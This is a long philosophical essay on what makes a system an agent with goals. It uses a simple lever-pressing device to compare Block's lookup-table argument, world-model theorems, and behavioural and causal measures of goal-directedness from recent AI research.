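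The third row comes from a footnote in which Block says that his machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it. In that case, nobody would have done its thinking. So although he often describes the machine as an echo of its programmers, he calls it unintelligent because it does so little processing.

### Does the verdict apply to a small, learned table?

Block argues that if people built a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, not its designers', just as ours is our own even if our parents did a great deal to produce it. The device has one very simple general method, repeating what has worked most often, so whatever credit it deserves for finding that L gives food belongs largely to the device.

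The device probably still isn't intelligent by Block's standard. He thinks intelligence requires "richness" of processing, which may involve applying abstract principles, though he admits he can't say exactly what that richness is. Two divisions and a comparison are unlikely to be enough. But this is an objection to how little the device does, not to its use of a table. R-Max also uses tables, but it uses them to look several steps ahead.

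Block's machine is also a weaker comparison because the device's behaviour was never that impressive. Block's example works because the machine's behaviour seems to show great intelligence and its inner workings show none. The device uses a simple method for learning which lever works, which is about what one would guess from watching it.

### Could such a machine exist?

One reply to Block is that nobody could build his machine. Shieber (2014), in *There can be no Turing-Test--passing memorizing machines*, calculates that under the laws of nature such a machine could pass a test of only a few seconds, because of limits on how much information space can hold and transmit.

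Block has two answers. He suggests that matter in some part of the universe might be infinitely divisible, which would allow unlimited storage in a small space. His better answer is that the machine only has to be logically possible. If intelligence is defined as the capacity to reply sensibly, even an imaginary machine that has this capacity but isn't intelligent is a counterexample.

This answer protects Block's claim about the definition, but it doesn't show that the Turing Test is useless as evidence. If no table could pass a long test in our universe, anything that did pass would have to work some other way. McDermott cites Copeland and Proudfoot, who argue that Turing needed to claim only that, in the actual world, whatever does well in his test thinks. Shieber's result supports this use of the test because it rules out one way of passing without thinking, though there might be others.

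Size also matters to some researchers because they think intelligence is partly the ability to avoid it. Block quotes the AI pioneers Newell and Simon, who said that the task of intelligence is to avert an exponential explosion of search. One could therefore define intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly without such an explosion, an amendment that Block says Dennett favours.

Block replies that the amendment concedes his main point, because it makes intelligence depend on what happens inside the system. He also finds the amendment ambiguous. If a system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, some compressed version of his machine might qualify. If it has to avoid the explosion entirely, people might not qualify, since our own methods may work only on problems of limited size. A computer could also imitate a person by calculating the movements of every particle in the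 person's body, which might not require an exploding search. Block doubts that such a computer would be intelligent, though he admits he hasn't fully argued for this.

The record-keeping agent also avoids the explosion, because its table doesn't grow with its history. This isn't enough to make it intelligent, since a thermostat avoids the explosion too. But the amendment identifies a real difference between the device and a giant table that copies it. The device stores eight numbers that summarise what past presses have in common, while the giant table needs trillions of entries.

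### Turning a thinking program into a table

McDermott challenges the part of Block's argument that most people accept, that the machine has no mental states. He starts by asking where the table's entries would come from. If an actor answers the judge live in the role of Aunt Bertha, the judge is obviously talking to a person. Instead of one actor, 10^367 actors could each prepare a reply to one possible message, so that the right reply is ready when the message arrives. The actors could also prepare two messages ahead, or three, or for the whole hour. McDermott sees no point at which the judge stops communicating with the actors, so he would bar a program that used a table of their replies from taking the Turing Test.

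He then describes a way to produce the table without actors. A programmer can turn a program into a table by working out in advance what it would do after every possible input. The device makes a small example. Suppose the dial stays at food, L has succeeded in 1 of 2 tries, and R has succeeded in 2 of 5. For the next three presses, the table is:

| Results so far | Next press |
|---|---|
| None | L |
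| Success | L |
| Failure | R |
| Success, success | L |
| Success, failure | L |
| Failure, success | R |
| Failure, failure | L |

In the last row, both levers have a rate of one in three, so the program takes the first in the list. A machine that followed this table would press the same levers as the device without storing or comparing any rates.

McDermott applies the same method to an imagined computer model of Aunt Bertha's mind. The model repeatedly reads a message, replies to it and updates its store of beliefs. A programmer adds a separate branch for each possible message, works out each reply and the new beliefs in advance, and repeats this until every branch covers the full hour. The programmer also draws any random numbers in advance. The result is Block's table. Ordinary compilers make similar but smaller changes to speed up programs, and none of the changes affects behaviour.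 McDermott finds no step at which an intelligent program would stop being intelligent. He concludes that if the model has mental states, so does the table, though he leaves conscious experience aside.

The lack of a clear dividing line is weak evidence on its own, since many small changes can add up to a large one. McDermott also calls the conversion mindless, but working out a reply in advance means running the model on that message. To write "R" in the third row of the small table above, somebody had to update the rates and compare them. The programmer's computer would have to run the model of Aunt Bertha through every possible conversation to fill in the large table. If running the model counts as thinking, the conversion involves an enormous amount of thinking, just as the actors' work did. The finished table would then store the results of that earlier thinking, which is close to what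 Block said about it.

McDermott is more persuasive when he responds to a comparison by the philosophers Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson. They liken Block's machine to someone who can find square roots only by looking them up and so doesn't fully understand what a square root is. McDermott answers that a computer is not a person doing a job. Nearly every program, including those that calculate square roots, relies at some level on a mechanism that looks up instructions.

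It also matters whether "table" refers to a mechanism or just a description. Russell and Norvig point out that one can describe any agent by listing its action after every possible history. The seven rows above describe the device correctly, but the device doesn't contain them. Block's objection applies only to a system that uses such a list to produce its behaviour.

### A capable table contains a model of its world

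*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that a sufficiently capable policy must contain information about how the world works, however a system stores it. This includes a policy stored as a table, which some people object to because a list of actions seems to contain no such information.

Their proof assumes a world with a finite number of states, which the agent can observe completely. Each action in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A world model is a set of estimates of these probabilities. The agent's policy takes a goal and the history so far and gives an action. A goal can be a sequence of up to n steps that the agent must complete in order, or a choice between several such sequences.

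The agent's failure rate, δ, limits how far it can fall short of the best possible policy. If the best policy would reach a goal 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must reach it at least 72% of the time. The agent must meet this standard for every goal of up to n steps, although the proof uses only a small selection of them.

Richens and colleagues recover the probabilities by giving the agent pairs of goals and observing which one it pursues. Suppose L brings food 80% of the time, and the agent must press it ten times. The two goals are to get food on at most r presses or on more than r. If r is 7, "more than 7" has a 68% chance of success, so a perfect agent pursues that goal. If r is 8, "at most 8" has a 62% chance, so the agent switches. The switch at 8 shows that L's true rate is between about 74% and 84%. With 100 presses, a switch at 80 would narrow the range to between about 79.4%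 and 80.4%. This method doesn't require looking inside the agent or watching L bring food.

An imperfect agent may switch slightly too early or too late, which makes the estimate less exact. If P is the true probability, the theorem guarantees that:

`error ≤ √( 2P(1 - P) / ((n - 1)(1 - δ)) )`

For P = 0.8 and a perfect agent, the error is at most 0.18 when n is 11 and 0.06 when n is 101. If the agent has a failure rate of 0.5, the error is still at most 0.08 when n is 101. So an agent that often fails must still contain an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals.

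Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on records of random actions, with longer records for the more capable agents. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the conditions of the theorem. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

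They also prove that the result doesn't hold for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, such as this device. If the device chooses correctly and presses L for food, we can infer that L is at least as likely as R to bring food, but we can't infer the actual rates, which might be 0.8 and 0.2, or 0.02 and 0.01. The device stores estimates of these rates in its records, but it doesn't need them to press the right lever, since the two-line card gives the same presses without them.

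The theorem applies to a giant table that achieves enough multi-step goals. Such a table contains a model of its world, spread over the rows where its actions switch from pursuing one goal to pursuing another. Richens and colleagues say that a capable agent must have learned this model, but their proof depends only on the policy, so a table that formed by accident would contain the same model without having learned anything.

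The proof covers only worlds that the agent can observe completely. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that see only part of their surroundings and shows that somewhat less general agents also contain enough information to recover a world model.

Neither result refutes Block, because a system can contain information without using it. Richens and colleagues say they have shown only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it. Someone who extracted the model from a giant table could use it to work out how to reach a goal that the table doesn't cover. The table itself couldn't do this, because it has no row for that goal and no procedure for using the model.

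## Tests applied from outside the system

Dennett's test for goals, like the method of Richens and colleagues, depends only on behaviour. A system passes if treating it as a rational agent reliably predicts what it does. But people can describe almost anything as having a goal. They can say, for example, that a falling stone wants to reach the ground. Several researchers have therefore tried to calculate how much assuming a goal improves predictions of a system's behaviour.

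### Agent or reactive machine?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of describing the same behaviour. The first is a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs. The second is a goal, with the assumption that the system takes the best action to reach it except when it makes a mistake. They call a system that fits the first description a "device", but "reactive machine" avoids confusion with the lever device.

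Three of Dennett's examples illustrate the comparison. Newtonian physics explains a falling stone better than "it wants to reach the ground", which doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The third example is a game-playing computer, such as the part of the Go program AlphaGo that picks moves without looking ahead. Stating its rule requires a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. So a purely reactive system can still be easier to understand as an agent.

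To get a number, Orseau and colleagues treat the two descriptions as equally likely at the outset and apply Bayes' rule:

`odds of "agent" = chance of the behaviour if it is an agent / chance of the behaviour if it is a reactive machine`

Suppose an observer watches the trained lever device press L ten times with the dial at food and R ten times with the dial at water. A reactive machine could have any probability of pressing L at each setting, and the observer treats every probability as equally likely at first. The chance of ten L presses in a row at food is then 1/11, and the chance of all twenty presses is 1/121.

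An agent could make mistakes at any rate and have one of three goals: to get whatever the dial shows, always to get food, or always to get water. Under the first goal, the probability of the twenty presses is 1/21. If the levers work the same way whatever the dial shows, each of the other goals fits only half the presses, and the probability under each is almost zero. The average over the three goals is about 1/63, so the odds are 121 to 63, or about 1.9 to 1, in favour of "agent".

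The agent description does better because it needs only one error rate, whereas the rule needs a separate tendency for each setting. With ten settings and ten presses at each, the odds in favour of the agent description would exceed 20 million to 1. A giant table with a simple purpose would therefore look very much like an agent on this test, because its goal is much shorter to state than its list of rows. The test ignores how the table works, as Dennett intended, and Block would object to that.

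The odds also depend on which goals the observer considers. If the observer had started with 100 possible goals and the extra ones fitted the presses badly, the same twenty presses would favour "reactive machine" by about 17 to 1. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the probability subjective. In principle, they would consider every computable rule and give shorter ones more weight. But a rule could then consist of a general planning program plus a goal, so any agent could be described as a reactive machine by making the description longer by a fixed amount. They suggest reducing this problem by also counting the time a rule takes to compute.

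The method was tested on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Described as a reactive machine, the triangle responds only to what is in front of it and to its own last move. This gives 24 possible situations, so its rule is a lookup table with 24 rows. Described as an agent, the triangle heads for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with some mistakes.

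| Path of the triangle | Better description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | Reactive machine | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 were enough | Agent | Nearly 100,000 to 1 |
| 100 random moves | Reactive machine | About 12 to 1 |

The triangle's clumsy path to the blue balloon counts as strong evidence of a goal because that balloon was hard to reach. On another path, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon and then turned towards the green one. This path looked more like a reactive machine's until Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals occasionally. Someone who couldn't see the dial on the lever device would have the same trouble, because the device's goal would seem to keep changing.

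The experimenter could steer the triangle along any path, so a verdict of "agent" did not mean that the triangle itself contained a goal.

### Goal-directedness in bits

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) also starts from Dennett, but it compares goal-based predictions only with random guessing. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is how much predictions improve when we suppose that a system pursues a particular goal.

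A goal doesn't yield a prediction by itself, because some systems pursue their goals more competently than others. So for each level of success, MacDermott and colleagues take the policy that achieves exactly that level and is otherwise as random as possible. (Entropy is a measure of randomness.) For a single decision, these policies all have the same form:

`chance of an action = e^(β × its expected utility) / sum of e^(β × expected utility) over all actions`

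The utility is 1 if the system gets what it supposedly wants and 0 otherwise. When β is zero, the policy is completely random. As β grows, the policy takes the best action more and more often, and when β is negative, it prefers the worst. The measure uses whichever β predicts the system's real behaviour best:

`score = average of log2(predicted chance of the action taken) + log2(number of actions)`

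With two actions, the score ranges from 0, when the goal doesn't help to predict the behaviour, to 1 bit, when the goal predicts it with certainty. In one of the paper's examples, a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.28 bits (0.19 in the natural logarithms the paper uses), and a mouse that always does so scores 1 bit.

Suppose the lever device has finished training and its dial shows food and water equally often. We first test the hypothesis that its goal is to get whatever the dial shows. Under this hypothesis, L is the better lever for food and R for water, and the device always presses the better one. A very large β predicts every press, so the score is 1 bit. We then test the hypothesis that its goal is always to get food. L is now the better lever at both settings, but the device presses it only half the time. The best prediction gives each lever a probability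 of one half, so the score is 0.

These scores change with how often the dial shows food:

| Supposed goal | Food half the time | Food 80% of the time | Food every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get whatever the dial shows | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always get food | 0 | 0.28 | 1 |
| Always get water | 0 | 0.28 | 1 |

If the dial never moves, the test can't distinguish the first two goals. The last row looks absurd because the measure ignores the sign of β, so a system that consistently avoids water scores as high as one that consistently seeks it. For the same reason, a device stuck on the worse lever scores the full 1 bit. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make the score negative whenever a system does worse than random behaviour.

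The two-line card also scores 1 bit for the goal of getting whatever the dial shows, since it presses the same levers. A version of the device that pressed at random one time in ten would score only about 0.71 bits, even though it would be the better learner. The score depends only on how well a goal predicts present behaviour, not on how the system acquired that behaviour.

The choice of variables matters even more. If the supposed goal can depend only on what comes out of the levers, no goal scores above 0, because the same lever is always best for it and the device presses each lever half the time. The score reaches 1 bit only if the goal can also depend on the dial. MacDermott and colleagues make this point about systems that take instructions, where the goal's variables must include the instructions. At the other extreme, a goal can refer to the actions themselves. The card then scores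 1 bit for "wanting" to press L at food and R at water, but any fixed rule would score the same way for "wanting" to do whatever it does.

They also prove that if a press can set off the sensor only by way of food, a system directed at the sensor's signal must score at least as high for the food as for the signal. Ordinary use therefore can't show that the device follows only the signal. To tell whether it follows the signal or the food, a tester has to change the setup, for example by swapping the sensor wires.

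MacDermott and colleagues tested policies on a grid with a cliff and gusts of wind. They varied the size of the target area and measured how goal-directed the optimal policy was for each size. The score was 37.8 with one target square (in natural logarithms, over many moves) and 16.8 with three. A larger target can be reached in more ways, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the system was aiming for it. But when they searched for the best-fitting goal, the score stayed between 32 and 36, because the policy always went to the nearest part of the target. The system looked strongly directed at a goal, though not quite the one the researchers had given it.

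### Changing what the levers do

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. This excludes a rock that happens to fit a pipe, because the rock would stay there even if the pipe were wider. They object that Orseau and colleagues consider only what a system actually does and so could mistake accidental success for agency.

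In the main example, a mouse stands on ice between two squares. It slips the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is in the right-hand square nine times out of ten. If the cheese is usually on the left, and the mouse can learn this, it goes left. It also changes direction if it starts to slip the wrong way more often than not. To find out what the mouse wants as an end in itself, the experimenter breaks the causal links one at a time. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, it has no reason to adapt to the ice, so it wanted the position only for the cheese.

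Suppose someone swaps what the two levers supply. A machine wired to the two-line card keeps pressing what are now the wrong levers, while the record-keeping agent eventually switches. The criterion therefore separates the learned table from the fixed one, which the previous two measures could not do. Kenton and colleagues also analyse a bandit algorithm, and under their method its choice of arm counts as a decision and its reward as a utility. But Butlin denies that systems for bandit problems are generally agents.

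The device's slow unlearning complicates this verdict. Kenton and colleagues measure a policy after learning has settled, which strictly takes infinitely many trials. Given unlimited time, the device is certain to change levers after the swap, but the average wait is infinite, and it would never respond to an improvement in R alone. The device can still qualify as an agent because their method needs only one change that alters the policy, but it is a much poorer agent than they assume in their mathematics.

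The device may even fail the formal test proposed by Kenton and colleagues, which requires a system's policy to stop responding to the food supply once its actions no longer affect anything. In the psychologists' test of belief, the device kept pressing L when food came 80% of the time whatever it did. If food never comes, the device soon alternates, pressing L about four times in five. Its presses therefore change with the food supply, although they have no effect in either case. Kenton and colleagues exclude such behaviour by assuming that an agent always picks the same policy among equally good ones, an assumption the device breaks.

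Once the device is frozen after training, it is like the card, except that it has a history of learning. Butlin counts such a device as an agent because of that history, whereas Kenton and colleagues hold that a trained policy that no longer learns is generally not one. But Kenton and colleagues add that the training process and the policy together are an agent, because training with different levers would have produced a different policy. They treat a thermostat the same way, since it wouldn't adapt if the heater began to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. By this reasoning, the two-line card and the engineer who wrote it are together an agent too.

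The next table combines the two approaches. It gives the system's score for getting whatever the dial shows, counted as negative when the system does worse than pressing at random. The last column shows the result of applying the criterion in words, without the formal complication.

| System | Score before the swap | Score long after the swap | Would adapt by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-line card | 1 | -1 | No |
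| Device with its updating switched off | 1 | -1 | No |
| Device that keeps learning | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Giant table that copies the learning device | 1 | 1 | Yes |

The last row shows that the method is limited, because a test based only on behaviour must treat the giant table and the learning device alike. The table's entries never change, but the lever it presses at a given dial setting changes with its earlier results. The table therefore adapts its policy if "policy" means the rule that maps dial settings to levers. If it means the rule that maps whole histories to levers, neither the table nor the device ever adapts, since the device's program is fixed too.

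MacDermott and colleagues criticise Kenton and colleagues' criterion for relying on a similar choice, since someone must label some variables as mechanisms, meaning the rules by which other variables behave. In the mouse example, the method finds an agent when the diagram includes these labels but not when it omits them, although the causal structure is essentially the same. MacDermott and colleagues also prefer a measure of degree to a yes-or-no answer. But they admit that their own measure may not hold when conditions change, and suggest that measuring behaviour under such changes may help.

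### Does the answer depend on who is asking?

Kenton and colleagues accept that their labels depend on what the modeller includes. In one example, a designer draws a blueprint, a factory builds a thermometer from it, and the thermometer reads correctly or not. If the model includes all three, the blueprint is the decision and a correct reading is the goal. The method labels the thermometer a decision if the modeller leaves out the blueprint, and the goal if the modeller leaves out the reading instead. They call such labels "frame-dependent", and Abel and colleagues later made the same claim about agency in general.

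This problem also arises within the lever device. Kenton and colleagues analyse a learner made of a "critic", which estimates the reward for each action, and an "actor", which follows the critic's advice. In a detailed model of this learner, their method finds two agents, the critic pursuing accurate estimates and the actor pursuing high ones. In a coarser model that leaves out the estimates, it finds a single agent that pursues reward. They regard both models as accurate. In the lever device, the stored rates correspond to the critic and the rule "take the highest" to the actor, so the number of agents it contains depends on how detailed the model is.

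Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their objections concern particular cases, such as when there is no cheese for the mouse to find, or when a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Random behaviour is then as good as any other, and MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives every policy a score of 0. That seems right, though Rajcic and Søgaard object that 0 is also the highest score available.

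Their objection about precision is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, cheese now, or relief from hunger, and it would run the same way in each case. The lever device's presses fit the goals "get food", "get food within ten seconds" and "break the beam in the food tray" equally well. Experiments can distinguish some of these goals, as the devaluation tests did for rats, but there will always be a finer distinction that nobody has tested.

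Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that measurement will work outside toy examples. If two mice compete for the same cheese, each mouse's best move depends on the other's, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious practical obstacle, but it doesn't show that the mice have no definite goals. Rajcic and Søgaard recognise this when they say that a failure to measure something may only mean that the model is inadequate.

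Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the system doesn't help, because different mechanisms can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is fairly weak evidence that goals leave no recognisable trace, because a better classifier might have found one, and Rajcic and Søgaard concede that the classifiers could be at fault. They also argue that part of a mouse's goal lies in its surroundings, since it might find cheese by searching only for something yellow. Similarly, the lever device's records show which lever it favours for "food", but not what "food" refers to.

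Rajcic and Søgaard think a score describes the fit between a system and the model that someone uses to study it. This doesn't make the score arbitrary. People who measure speed relative to the same thing get the same answer, and likewise everyone who includes the dial in the goal will give the lever device 1 bit, while everyone who leaves it out will give it 0. These results don't conflict, because they are for different goals. But the argument does undermine the hope that either goal will turn out to be the device's own. Rajcic and Søgaard don't reject such measures as practical tools, but they would prefer to study how goal-directed behaviour arises in realistic simulations with many agents.

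### Two creatures with different wiring

Some researchers think a system's internal causal structure can settle questions that an observer's frame cannot. In *A Tale of Two Animats* (2017), Albantakis describes simulated creatures that evolved to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. Each had two sensors, two motors and up to four other elements in its "brain". After 60,000 generations, 13 of 50 separate populations had produced a creature that never made a mistake.

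Albantakis compares two of these perfect performers. In one, signals run only forwards, from the sensors through the inner elements to the motors. In the other, two inner elements also affect each other. The two brains function very similarly and succeed equally well, so "it tries to catch small blocks" describes both. She attributes this description to the observer, because it restates the rule she used to select the creatures. Being able to read a block's size from a creature's inner states wouldn't show that the creature used the information.

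Albantakis uses integrated information theory to decide whether a goal could mean anything to the creature itself. The theory measures how much a system's parts constrain one another, beyond the effect of outside inputs. Its measure, Φ (phi), is roughly the information lost when the system is cut in the least damaging place. A brain that only passes signals forwards has a Φ of zero, because at least one part isn't influenced by the rest. She calls such a brain a cascade of switches with no boundary of its own. The two linked elements in the other brain have a Φ above zero, so on her account they form a single entity whether or not anybody treats them as one.

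Under this theory, the dial is clearly not part of the lever device, because it affects the rest of the device but nothing in the device affects it. The two-line card, whose signals run only from dial to lever, has a Φ of zero. The result for the record-keeping agent is less clear. Its presses determine which records change, and the records determine later presses, so its program contains a loop. But the theory applies to physical parts, so Φ could differ between two machines running this program on different circuits.

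The theory may show that something exists that could have a goal without showing that it has one. An engineer could add two switches to the card's wiring, each connected to the other, and leave every press unchanged. The pair would have a Φ above zero but would be no closer to wanting food. Albantakis estimates that the linked elements in her simple creature could at best distinguish something like "this way" from "that way", which is far less than a goal of catching small blocks. The comparison also won't persuade anyone who doubts that loops matter for having goals, since the creature without loops does just as well. Albantakis replies that more difficult environments favour integrated brains. When the creatures had to tell four sizes of block apart, evolution produced more integrated structures, although in principle a large enough forward-only brain could perform any task.

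### What AI researchers now count as an agent

AI researchers also need a definition of "agent" to compare systems and write rules for them. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) shows how far usage has drifted. In 2024 the AI company Anthropic described agents as systems in which language models direct their own processes and use of tools. LangChain, which makes software for building such systems, called an agent a system that uses a language model to decide the control flow of an application. Both definitions require a language model, so they exclude rats as well as the lever device.

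Bent proposes three minimum requirements for an agent. It must change its environment in a lasting and measurable way. It must pursue goals through planning and action over several steps, with goals that adapt to the environment. It must also keep a representation of its environment's state that persists between interactions and influences its decisions. These requirements explicitly exclude purely reactive systems and systems without memory. Systems that meet them vary along five dimensions, including learning and adaptation.

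The two-line card fails the second and third requirements. The record-keeping agent does better on the third, since its records last from one press to the next and guide its decisions. However, those records summarise past results and don't describe the present state of anything. The agent clearly fails the second requirement, because it never considers more than one press and can't adapt its goals. Two definitions from 2026, by Davoody Beni and by Friston and Constant, probably also exclude it, because both require a model of some kind.

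None of these definitions rules out a table as such. R-Max plans its way through the door to the lever using only tables. It would meet most of Bent's second requirement and all of the third, although its goal would still be whatever its designer chose to reward.
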